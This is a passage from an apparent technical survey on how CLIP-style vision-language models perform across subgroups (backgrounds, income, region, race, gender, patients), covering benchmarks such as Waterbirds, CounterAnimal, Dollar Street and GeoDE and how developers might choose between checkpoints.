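| Living-17 | Subclass, such as gibbon or gorilla within "ape" | 86.7% | 6.0% | 86.6% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Which of two datasets the image came from | 69.9% | 39.1% | 93.2% | 72.0% |

The paper's headline gap of 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy is for ResNet-50 on Living-17. The introduction attributes the 6.0% worst-group accuracy to CelebA, but the tables show a gap of only 7.9 points on that dataset. In the tables, ViT-L/14 has a slightly larger gap than ResNet-50 on Living-17, at 82.6 points.

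A model can have a small gap between subgroups because its accuracy is low on all of them. Zhang and Ré found no noticeable gap between world regions on FMoW, the satellite-image dataset, but zero-shot CLIP classifies only about a fifth of those images correctly.

### The same wording can help one model and hurt another

Zhang and Ré also tried prompts that name the groups, such as "a waterbird on a land background". The change in wording had very different effects on worst-group accuracy:

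| Benchmark | ResNet-50, ordinary prompts | ResNet-50, group prompts | ViT-L/14, ordinary prompts | ViT-L/14, group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 55.9% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 70.8% | 62.1% | 72.4% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% |

On CelebA, group prompts lowered ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 3 points and raised ViT-L/14's by 10. A developer comparing the two on this measure would therefore choose ResNet-50 with ordinary prompts, where it leads by 12 points, but ViT-L/14 with group prompts, where it leads by less than 2.

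The ordinary prompts were a carefully chosen baseline, because Zhang and Ré had picked the single template with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. A fair comparison would use the prompts that work best for each checkpoint on the same validation images. If the deployed system has to use fixed prompts, the developer should compare the checkpoints using those prompts.

The Living-17 results suggest that much of the reported gap comes from language. A model may represent a gorilla well but place it too far from the word "ape". Naming the subclasses raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 4% to 48% without changing the image encoder.

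Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Zhang and Ré report worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 25.7% to 47.0% for OpenAI CLIP models, while *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports 70.1%. Different prompts are a likely reason, although the model version may also contribute.

Adding prompts that don't fit the task can hurt accuracy on the worst classes while barely changing the average. Shao and colleagues added templates written for other datasets, such as "satellite photo of a …", to the prompts for ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, the overall accuracy of the averaged prompts fell only from 68.2% to 67.6%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 1.2% to 0.4%.

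Prompt wording matters less for how accuracy varies across visual factors. Tu and colleagues tested five CLIP models with several sets of prompts, including sets written by GPT-4. Overall accuracy changed, but accuracy on images with a given factor stayed close to the value predicted from overall accuracy.

### Correcting the worst group without retraining CLIP

A developer with labelled images can leave CLIP's weights unchanged and train a small network, called an adapter, that turns each image vector into a new one. The classifier then compares the new vector with the same text vectors as before. Zhang and Ré's adapters have two layers and about 1% as many parameters as the model they correct.

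Ordinary training can make the worst group much worse. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CelebA:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.9% | 74.0% |
| Linear classifier | 94.7% | 11.9% |
| Ordinary adapter | 94.2% | 36.1% |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.7% | 90.0% |

The linear classifier has the highest average accuracy and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy. Its training set contains few images from the rarest group, so it can reach a low average loss without learning to recognise them.

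The contrastive adapter, which Zhang and Ré propose, uses zero-shot mistakes as a stand-in for missing group labels:

1. Run the zero-shot classifier on the training images and find those it gets wrong.
2. For each of these, pick images of the same class that it gets right, and similar-looking images from other classes.
3. Train the adapter to move the misclassified image towards the first set and away from the second.
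4. Alongside this, train it to classify images in the usual way, repeating the misclassified images until they are as numerous as the others.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also improved, from 36.6% to 83.7% for ResNet-50 and from 25.7% to 86.9% for ViT-L/14. With ResNet-50, however, an ordinary adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than this method on Living-17 (70.7% against 62.0%) and CIFAR-10.02 (68.8% against 60.7%). The method also still requires knowing the groups, since Zhang and Ré used group labels on the validation images to choose the training settings.

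On the worst group in Waterbirds, ResNet-50 does better than ViT-L/14 before the correction but worse after it. A low zero-shot score can mean that the image vectors contain the right information but lie too close to the wrong text vector. Developers who will use a model as released should therefore compare zero-shot scores, but those who plan to train an adapter should compare the candidates with adapters attached.

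### Real animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same problem in natural photographs. To build their dataset, CounterAnimal, they collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these 45 animals, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

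The selecting model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 88% against the sky to 42% in trees. Other CLIP models had smaller drops, which depended on their size and training data:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
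| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs made little difference to ViT-B/16, while filtering the data helped a lot. Larger models trained on the same data also had smaller drops. But ViT-L/14 trained on either filtered dataset did better on the hard photographs than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

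As on FMoW, a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model. The DataComp version of ViT-L/14 has a smaller drop than the DFN version but gets slightly fewer hard photographs right. MiniGPT-4, a chatbot that accepts images, dropped by only 8 points, but it recognised 40% of the hard animals even with only 20 classes to choose from.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost between 14 and 21. But this comparison is biased against CLIP, because the researchers deliberately selected photographs that a CLIP model did badly on, to find misleading cues that CLIP models learn. The results show that CLIP has weaknesses that older tests miss, but not that ImageNet-trained models are more robust in general.

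Theory also gives a reason to expect CLIP models to learn such cues. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, one feature for the object and one for the background. They proved that if the background is prominent enough and almost always goes with the same caption, training matches the caption to the background. The model then makes many errors when that background and caption no longer go together.

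One experiment used images of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of the training images in each class sharing a background colour. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own contrastive loss made it no more robust to a change of background colour than ordinary supervised training did. Captions that mentioned the background colour didn't help either.

### How much of the drop is due to background?

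The easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo in water is usually standing and a flamingo in the sky is flying, so a model may fail on the sky photographs because of the pose. Agarwal and colleagues tried to identify which parts of each image caused CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. They grouped similar patches of each image, blocked the model's attention to one group at a time, and measured how much the similarity to the predicted class fell. If the most important patches were mostly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven.

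OpenAI's ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones wrong. The background was held responsible for 6.2% of errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. If those two percentages are shares of all errors, as they appear to be, the background led to errors on 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. That would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

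This probably underestimates the role of background, because a background can affect a decision without being the most important part of the image. Suppose a model scores "polar bear" and "brown bear" almost equally for a photo of a polar bear, and the grass in the background makes it choose "brown bear". The bear may still contribute most to the prediction, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals.

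Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) does this with OCCAM, a method that uses masks to isolate the object before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the gap between easy and hard photographs hardly changed, at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 and 6 for a ViT-H/14. These models' hard photographs must therefore also be harder for reasons other than the background, such as pose or distance.

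CounterAnimal still identifies photographs that are difficult for CLIP models, whatever the reason. A developer who only wants to know which model recognises more animals in unusual places can compare models' accuracy on its hard group. Fixing the problem requires knowing the cause, because training on varied backgrounds won't help much if the difficulty comes from pose.

### Does Waterbirds predict anything about real use?

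The best argument for Waterbirds is that its artificial images isolate the effect of the background better than natural photographs can. Researchers paste the birds onto backgrounds, so they can compare similar birds on water and on land without the differences in pose that complicate CounterAnimal. When accuracy on waterbirds falls from 88% on water to 70% on land, the background is the obvious explanation.

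On the other side, few users will ever ask a model to sort pasted birds into "waterbirds" and "landbirds". These are broad, unusual labels, and the scores depend heavily on how the prompts express them. More importantly, Waterbirds and CounterAnimal can rank the same models in opposite orders:

| OpenAI model | Waterbirds, worst group | CounterAnimal, hard group |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 56.6% |
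| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 70.3% |

A developer choosing by zero-shot performance on Waterbirds would pick ViT-B/16, which is 14 points less accurate on real animals in difficult settings. Waterbirds is good evidence that a background can change CLIP's answer, but zero-shot scores on it are a weak basis for choosing which checkpoint to release.

A better test would use the classes the model will have to recognise. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with strong misleading cues and images with weak ones. The gap in accuracy varied greatly between classes, but models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Switching to another checkpoint may therefore help little with the hardest classes. If a class matters, the developer should collect photographs of it in settings where it seldom appears and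 test every candidate on them.

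## Subgroups defined by region, income and personal traits

A photograph of a stove rarely shows which country the stove is in or how much the household earns, so researchers have to record these facts when they collect the images. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, includes household income, and GeoDE, a similar collection, includes which of six world regions each photograph comes from. For tests on people, researchers use photographs of faces that annotators have labelled by race, gender and age.

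### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of household items, such as toothbrushes, sofas and cooking pots, from homes in dozens of countries. Each photograph comes with the object's name, its location and the household's income on an international scale. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, grouped the homes into three income levels and four regions, with these numbers of images:

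| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

In a test of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 without further training, using the 80 prompt templates from the original CLIP paper, top-5 accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five most likely ones. For the worst classes, mostly kitchen and bathroom items, the gap was over 50%. Other kinds of models, trained without captions, had similar drops.

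Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure. A model is scored as correct on a photograph of a stove even if it ranks four other objects above "stove", so accuracy would be lower in a product that shows users only the top choice.

CLIP's accuracy also differed between regions, but this is hard to interpret because the homes photographed in each region also differed in income. More than half of the African images in the table come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. As an invented example, suppose a model's accuracy depended only on income and was 65% in low-income homes, 80% in medium-income homes and 90% in high-income homes. With the image counts above, it would score 72% in Africa and 85% in Europe. A developer who looked only at regions would find a gap of 13 points, even though region had no effect. Comparing homes with similar incomes in different regions would separate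 the effects of region and income, but there are only 280 high-income images from Africa.

GeoDE, by contrast, has similar numbers of images from each region. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object, and obtained 61,940 images at a cost of $1.08 each. They then measured the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32, this time counting only the top choice:

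| Region | Countries that supplied most of the images | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 78.7% |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 79.9% |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 81.9% |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Turkey | 84.0% |
| The Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 84.4% |
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 85.8% |

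The 7-point gap between Europe and Africa is modest, but it is an average, and some objects have much larger gaps. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. With about 260 images per object in each region, chance can't explain differences this large. After a strict correction for testing 40 objects, Ramaswamy and colleagues still found that accuracy varied significantly by region for 21 of them. As with the satellite images, adding the class to the core attributes would raise W_α.

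### Texture, darkness and clutter

To find out why accuracy falls in poorer homes, Gustafson and colleagues hired annotators to describe about 14,000 Dollar Street images. The annotators compared each image with three typical examples of its class and chose from 16 factors, such as colour, pose and background, to describe what made it different. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

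$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})-P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 1 means a factor is twice as common among the model's mistakes as among all images. In low-income homes, CLIP's mistakes were most strongly associated with unusual texture (1.7), partly hidden objects (1.2) and darker lighting (0.9). In high-income homes, the main factor was objects that appeared small (2.8). Texture made an image distinctive in 10.2% of low-income cases and 2.0% of high-income ones.

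These ratios are easy to overinterpret. If texture is marked in 10.2% of low-income images and has an error ratio of 1.7, it is marked in about 28% of the misclassified ones. Making those images as easy to classify as the rest would remove about a fifth of the mistakes, so most of the mistakes must have other causes. The results also depend on the choice of typical examples, which were the images that another network, a ResNet-50, had classified correctly with the most confidence. "Unusual texture" therefore partly means "unlike the images that networks already classify easily".

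In one experiment, a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture was 4.1 points more accurate than an ordinary one on low-income images with unusual texture, but only 0.8 points more accurate overall (33.0% compared with 32.2%). This is some evidence that texture matters, but neither network was a CLIP model.

Gustafson and colleagues also compared two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer as its image encoder and one with a ResNet. On images where the object appeared unusually large, the transformer was right 80.4% of the time and the ResNet 73.9%. There were only about 50 such images, and the percentages match 37 and 34 correct answers out of 46. A difference of three images is far too small to guide a choice of model.

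GeoDE may show a smaller gap than Dollar Street because its photographers were instructed to use good lighting, keep the object unobstructed and make it fill at least a quarter of the image. Those rules exclude many of the dark, cluttered photographs on which CLIP performed poorly. A developer whose users will photograph their own kitchens should therefore not take a good GeoDE score as evidence that the model will work in poorer homes.

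### Three worst-group scores among 38 tasks

Gadre and colleagues include both collections in DataComp's 38 tasks. They score three of the tasks by the worst group instead of the average:

| Task | Groups | Score | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | World regions | Worst-region accuracy | 22,108 |
| Dollar Street | Income levels | Worst-income top-5 accuracy | 3,503 |
| GeoDE | World regions | Worst-region accuracy | 12,488 |

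FMoW is the satellite-image collection on which CLIP and its rivals did worst in Africa. Scoring these tasks by the worst group prevents good results in one region from hiding bad results in another, but the average over 38 tasks then hides most of the difference again. If a model's accuracy in the worst region of GeoDE falls by 10 points, its average falls by

$$\frac{10}{38}\approx 0.26\ \text{points}$$

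DataComp averages scores over 38 tasks, so a 10-point gain on one of them, such as handwritten digits, would cancel a 10-point fall on a worst-group task. A 10-point fall on all three worst-group tasks would lower the average by 0.79 points. At DataComp's largest scale, the best training set beat another filtered set by 1.3 points, 66.3% to 65.0%, so it would still have ranked higher after such a fall.

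On Dollar Street, models with higher average accuracy had a larger gap between that average and their accuracy on the poorest homes. As on FMoW, a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy in the worst group, but a developer can't assume that a better general model will have a smaller gap. On GeoDE, Gadre and colleagues found no such trend, and accuracy rose in all regions as they scaled up training.

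### Gender accuracy and crime-related labels

A model that classifies faces can misjudge some groups of people more often than others, and it can also attach insulting labels to them. Radford and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP for both problems. In one kind of test, the model had to classify a face by race, gender or age. In the other, the possible answers included descriptions such as "black woman" and "indian man", along with either crime-related words, such as "thief" and "criminal", or the names of animals.

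Gadre and colleagues repeated these tests with two ViT-L/14 models. They had trained the "filtered" model on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images in which they had blurred the faces they detected. The "mixed" model's training data also included four outside collections with unblurred faces. These are the results on FairFace, a collection of over 100,000 faces balanced by race:

| Race label | Gender accuracy on men, filtered | Gender accuracy on men, mixed | Crime-related label, filtered | Crime-related label, mixed |
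|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 79.3% | 89.2% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 91.3% | 94.8% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 93.2% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.4% | 93.4% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 95.7% | 97.4% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 83.0% | 90.2% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 80.7% | 90.6% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

The last two columns cover men and women together. The mixed model classified gender more accurately than the filtered model for men of every race. It was less accurate for Black women, at 89.2% compared with 95.4%, but the two models differed by at most 1.2 points for other women. The accuracy for Black women was the mixed model's lowest for any combination of race and gender, while the filtered model's lowest was 79.3%. A developer who chose by worst-group gender accuracy would therefore prefer the mixed model.

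The filtered model did better on crime-related labels. The mixed model gave such a label to 35.3% of Southeast Asian faces, while the filtered model's highest rate for any group was 24.3%. For East Asian faces, the mixed model was ten percentage points more accurate at classifying men's gender, but it used crime-related labels more than three times as often. Neither model labelled more than 0.2% of any group as animals, although Radford and colleagues had found this to be a larger problem with OpenAI's CLIP.

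Accuracy can't measure this second kind of harm, because computing accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. No face has "criminal" as its correct label, so the harm depends on how often the model applies that label and to which people.

The test itself has a weakness, since the model has to choose from a fixed list. The filtered model's rate was highest for white faces and lowest for Black ones, which common stereotypes would not predict. This may be because web captions seldom mention that a person is white. "White man" might then match such faces poorly, leaving "suspicious person" as the closest option. If so, the rate depends partly on how well the other descriptions fit. Adding a plain "person" to the list could change the results, so developers should test with the labels they intend to use.

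### Associations in 131 models

Another way to test associations, which doesn't depend on a list of competing labels, is to use the model as a search engine. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes a word, retrieves the 100 FairFace images with the most similar vectors, and counts how many come from each group. FairFace has seven race labels in roughly equal numbers, so if the word had no association with race, each label would appear on about 14 of the 100 faces.

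Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models by their associations with pleasant and unpleasant concepts. For each image or text w, they calculated its average cosine similarity to a set A of pleasant items, minus its average similarity to a set B of unpleasant ones. If s(w) is this difference, the association for two groups X and Y is

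$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{X}s(w)-\operatorname{mean}_{Y}s(w)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(w) \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

For example, if s averages 0.02 for young faces and 0.01 for old ones, and its standard deviation is 0.02, then d is 0.5. A positive d means the model associates young faces with pleasant things more strongly than it does old faces. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a small difference in similarity can produce a large d. A developer also can't tell from d how many images the model will misclassify.

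The training dataset had the clearest effect. Compared with models trained on CC12M, which replaces names in its captions with a word such as "person", d was higher by 0.61 for the DFN datasets, 0.39 for WebLI, 0.36 for DataComp and 0.33 for LAION. The DFN datasets consist of image-caption pairs that a neural network selected for high quality. Model size, architecture and the number of training pairs had no significant effect. Other findings on the amount of data differ. An earlier comparison of nine CLIP models linked larger datasets to less bias, while *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites research in which larger datasets led models to learn subtler human biases.

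Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for performance tends to increase bias. I think this goes further than their results allow. Eight of their 26 tests measure whether the model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, or more with musical instruments than with weapons. The regression pools these with the tests about people, which cover race, gender and age. A better model should probably show these associations, so part of the higher d for filtered data may reflect better training.

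Associations for flowers and instruments correlated with performance on other tasks at between 0.44 and 0.82, but the correlations for race and age were mostly not significant. In the tests that compared images of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the arrangement closest to zero-shot classification, the average associations for race and age went against the usual stereotypes. The results do show that models differ a lot in their associations, and that a developer can't predict these from a model's size.

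### Training data and accuracy across groups

Datasets that do badly on association tests may do well on worst-group accuracy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured the worst-group accuracy of 194 public models on CelebA, where gender is a misleading cue for hair colour. Models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average, 86.2%, even though the DFN family had the strongest associations in the comparison by Ghate and colleagues. But models trained on the smaller DFN-2B averaged only 73.3%, so the dataset family is not a reliable guide to worst-group accuracy either.

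Sarridis and colleagues found 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, but less accurate on CelebA's worst group, blond men, in 16. For example, moving from the smallest to the largest SigLIP 2 model with an input size of 256 pixels raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.3% to 84.5%, but lowered accuracy for blond men from 86.7% to 85.9%.

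On CelebA, the 15 SigLIP 2 models averaged 86.4% on the worst group, compared with 87.0% for the 11 original SigLIP models, although Tschannen and colleagues report improved fairness for SigLIP 2. This doesn't refute their claim, since fairness can refer to many groups and tasks, and hair colour is a narrow test. But a claim of "improved fairness" is of little use to a developer without the groups, the task and the metric.

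### Patients

Subgroup tests are more important in medicine but harder to do. The Harvard-FairVLMed dataset contains eye images and clinical notes for detecting glaucoma, along with each patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) repeated an earlier evaluation on these data. The researchers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. They measured the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with glaucoma higher than a random patient without it.

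The classifier did better for Asian, male, non-Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients than for others, as the earlier evaluation had found. Fine-tuning CLIP on the medical images raised the AUC for groups defined by race, gender and ethnicity. However, it did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups in how often the classifier predicts disease or in its error rates. Closing the first gap is a questionable fairness goal in medicine, because if glaucoma is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier will predict it more often there.

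The results also varied a lot between training runs, and some ethnic and language groups were very small. The researchers therefore consider the evidence for the original claim weak. The variation is a particular problem for model choice, because a developer who trains each candidate only once may choose the luckier run.

General benchmarks help little here. DataComp has two tasks on detecting cancer in tissue samples, but Gadre and colleagues found that all their models performed close to random guessing on both.

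### How reliable are the group labels?

Annotators assign race labels to faces by appearance, so the labels may differ from how people describe themselves. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that race and gender aren't fixed categories, and say they ran the tests partly for continuity with earlier work. Their gender label has only two values. UTKFace, the other face dataset they used, has a single "Asian" label, while FairFace separates East and Southeast Asian people.

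Changing the collection can change which group has the lowest accuracy. On FairFace, the filtered model identified the gender of 79.3% of Black men correctly, the lowest of any group. On UTKFace, its accuracy for Black men was 95.4%, and the worst group was Asian men, at 73.1%. The two collections differ in both photographs and labels, so the 16-point gap for Black men has no single obvious cause. A developer who used only one collection could try to fix the wrong problem.

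*From Global to Local* (2025) uses two sets of everyday photographs, PHASE and COCO, with labels for skin tone and gender, but the groups in each set are unequal in size. If a search for "doctor" in such a set returns mostly men, the result may reflect who is in the photographs as well as what the model has learned.

Regions can be just as coarse. GeoDE's "Africa" images come mainly from three countries, and all the photographers used a smartphone app, so the images may not represent the poorest homes even in those countries. None of its six regions covers India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, and the Americas don't include the United States or Canada. The worst-region score can't be used to detect failures in places the dataset leaves out. Dollar Street also leaves out low-income homes in Europe, and its 339 low-income images from the Americas are too few for reliable results on individual objects.

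Object labels can be wrong too. Gustafson and colleagues report that their annotators disputed the object label on 2,476 images, or 18.1% of those they examined. The researchers then asked people from several countries to judge the disputed images. These people also rejected the label about half the time, and those from the photograph's region rejected it as often as outsiders did. Regional differences in what words mean therefore don't seem to be the main cause of these disputes.

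These disputes could inflate the income gap. Gustafson and colleagues list five classes with especially large gaps in accuracy between income levels: sofas, toilet paper, living rooms, kitchen sinks and showers. All except living rooms are also among the ten classes whose labels people disputed most. In some photographs, CLIP may have been marked wrong for not identifying a sofa where most people wouldn't either. Recalculating the gap without the disputed images would show how much of it comes from disputed labels.

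## From subgroup scores to a choice of model

A developer who has scored several checkpoints on several subgroups still has to choose one to release. Subgroup tests take time and labelled images, so it makes sense to check first whether the models with higher average accuracy also do better on their worst group. If they do, average accuracy is enough to choose between them.

### When average accuracy is enough

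In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar test data. On many datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line when they plotted one accuracy against the other. For FMoW, the satellite-image collection, they plotted accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013 against accuracy in the worst region from 2016 to 2018. Across 162 models, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in worst-region accuracy. A developer choosing among those models could mostly have relied on average accuracy.

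The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simplified case. Suppose that there are two classes and that the examples of each form a round cloud of points. In the new data, the distance between the centres of the clouds changes by a factor a and their width by a factor c, and the centres also drift in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained only on the old data,

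$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. If a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with an old accuracy of 90% falls to 82%, and one with 80% falls to 72%. Both lose accuracy, but their order stays the same.

This argument assumes that the classifier's weights are unrelated to the direction of the drift. Pretraining on other data can break this assumption if those data already include the new conditions, which is a reason to expect CLIP models to fall off the line. Miller and colleagues tested two zero-shot CLIP models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and both were slightly above the line. Li and colleagues' satellite comparison also supports this expectation, since CLIP and DenseNet ERM tied on the earlier images but not on the later ones.

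A good fit over a wide range of models also doesn't show which of two close models is better. When a line explains 98.4% of the variation, the typical distance from the line is still about an eighth of the overall spread. If worst-region accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across models, models with the same average would differ by about a point.

Some datasets had no useful line. Camelyon17, for example, contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new one.

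### When gains for the majority cost the minority

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of subgroups directly in *Accuracy on the Curve*. They trained 500 networks on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from scratch. In a typical dataset, 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority.

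In three of the datasets, a misleading cue was correlated with the class. For example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy gave a curve, and along part of it, networks with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. Using a probit scale did not straighten this curve. In the other three datasets, the minority was rare but there was no misleading cue, and the probit scale straightened the curve, in agreement with Miller and colleagues.

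Liang and colleagues also tested the cue's effect by changing only the strength of the correlation between group and class, while keeping the number of training images in each class and each group fixed. The curve bent more when the correlation was stronger.

The average can easily miss losses of this kind, and so can a method that predicts models' accuracy on new, unlabeled images from how often the models agree with each other. This method sometimes works, but when there is a misleading cue, models tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree often and the predicted accuracy is too high.

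The two papers suggest that average accuracy is a reasonable guide when groups differ mainly in how common they are, but a poor one when a cue such as background points to the wrong class. Neither paper compares a large set of CLIP-style models. The closest evidence for those models is Sarridis and colleagues' finding that larger models nearly always did better on ImageNet but often did worse on blond men. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting the candidates' majority and minority accuracies against each other before choosing, which takes a few minutes once the scores exist.

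### Four CLIP models on Waterbirds

In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of CLIP model on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. All four models were trained on LAION-2B and used 80 prompts per class, so neither the training data nor the number of prompts explains the differences in their results.

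| Model | Average | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 64.88% | 88.47% | 34.55% | 59.03% | 94.39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.20% | 95.57% | 63.81% | 50.93% | 85.98% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.65% | 95.30% | 52.51% | 71.03% | 92.52% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.55% | 96.27% | 71.65% | 41.28% | 68.85% |

ViT-H/14 has the highest average accuracy, but it recognises only 41.28% of waterbirds on land. ViT-L/14 has a lower average but the highest worst-group accuracy, at 52.51%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set that has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so landbirds make up 78% of the images. ViT-H/14 gets its high average by doing well on landbirds.

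The winner also depends on the task. Peng and colleagues ran the same models on UrbanCars, which combines cars with urban or rural backgrounds, and on COCO-GB, a set of everyday photographs with equal numbers of men and women:

| Measure | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, accuracy with a mismatched background | 36.4% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| COCO-GB, lower of the accuracies for women and men | 83.2% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

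None of the four models is the robust choice in general. ViT-L/14 does best on Waterbirds' worst group but has the lowest score on mismatched cars in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars differences may be chance, since the percentages suggest only 250 images, but they don't support choosing ViT-L/14. The largest model does best on COCO-GB.

### Choosing without group labels

Developers often know the class of each validation image but not its background or region. Yang and colleagues studied how to choose a model in that situation as part of SubpopBench, a benchmark with 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. They trained over 10,000 models using 20 training methods. For each model, they compared the worst-group accuracy under several rules for when to stop training with the worst-group accuracy at the best stopping point in hindsight.

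| Rule, applied to validation data | Average shortfall in points | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 30.9 | 1.9 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 20.3 | 20.9 |

Choosing models by their worst-class score worked best on average, and much better than choosing by overall accuracy. The advantage was largest on datasets such as the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, where about 90% of the images belong to one class. A model can reach high overall accuracy there while missing most of the rarer class, but its worst-class score will be low. In MetaShift, the dataset of cats and dogs, the classes are nearly equal in size, and the two rules performed about the same.

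Two of the 12 datasets have no attribute labels, so their worst group is presumably just their worst class, which favours choosing by worst-class accuracy. Leaving them out hardly changes the result. The average shortfall becomes 2.6 points when choosing by worst-class accuracy and 11.6 when choosing by overall accuracy.

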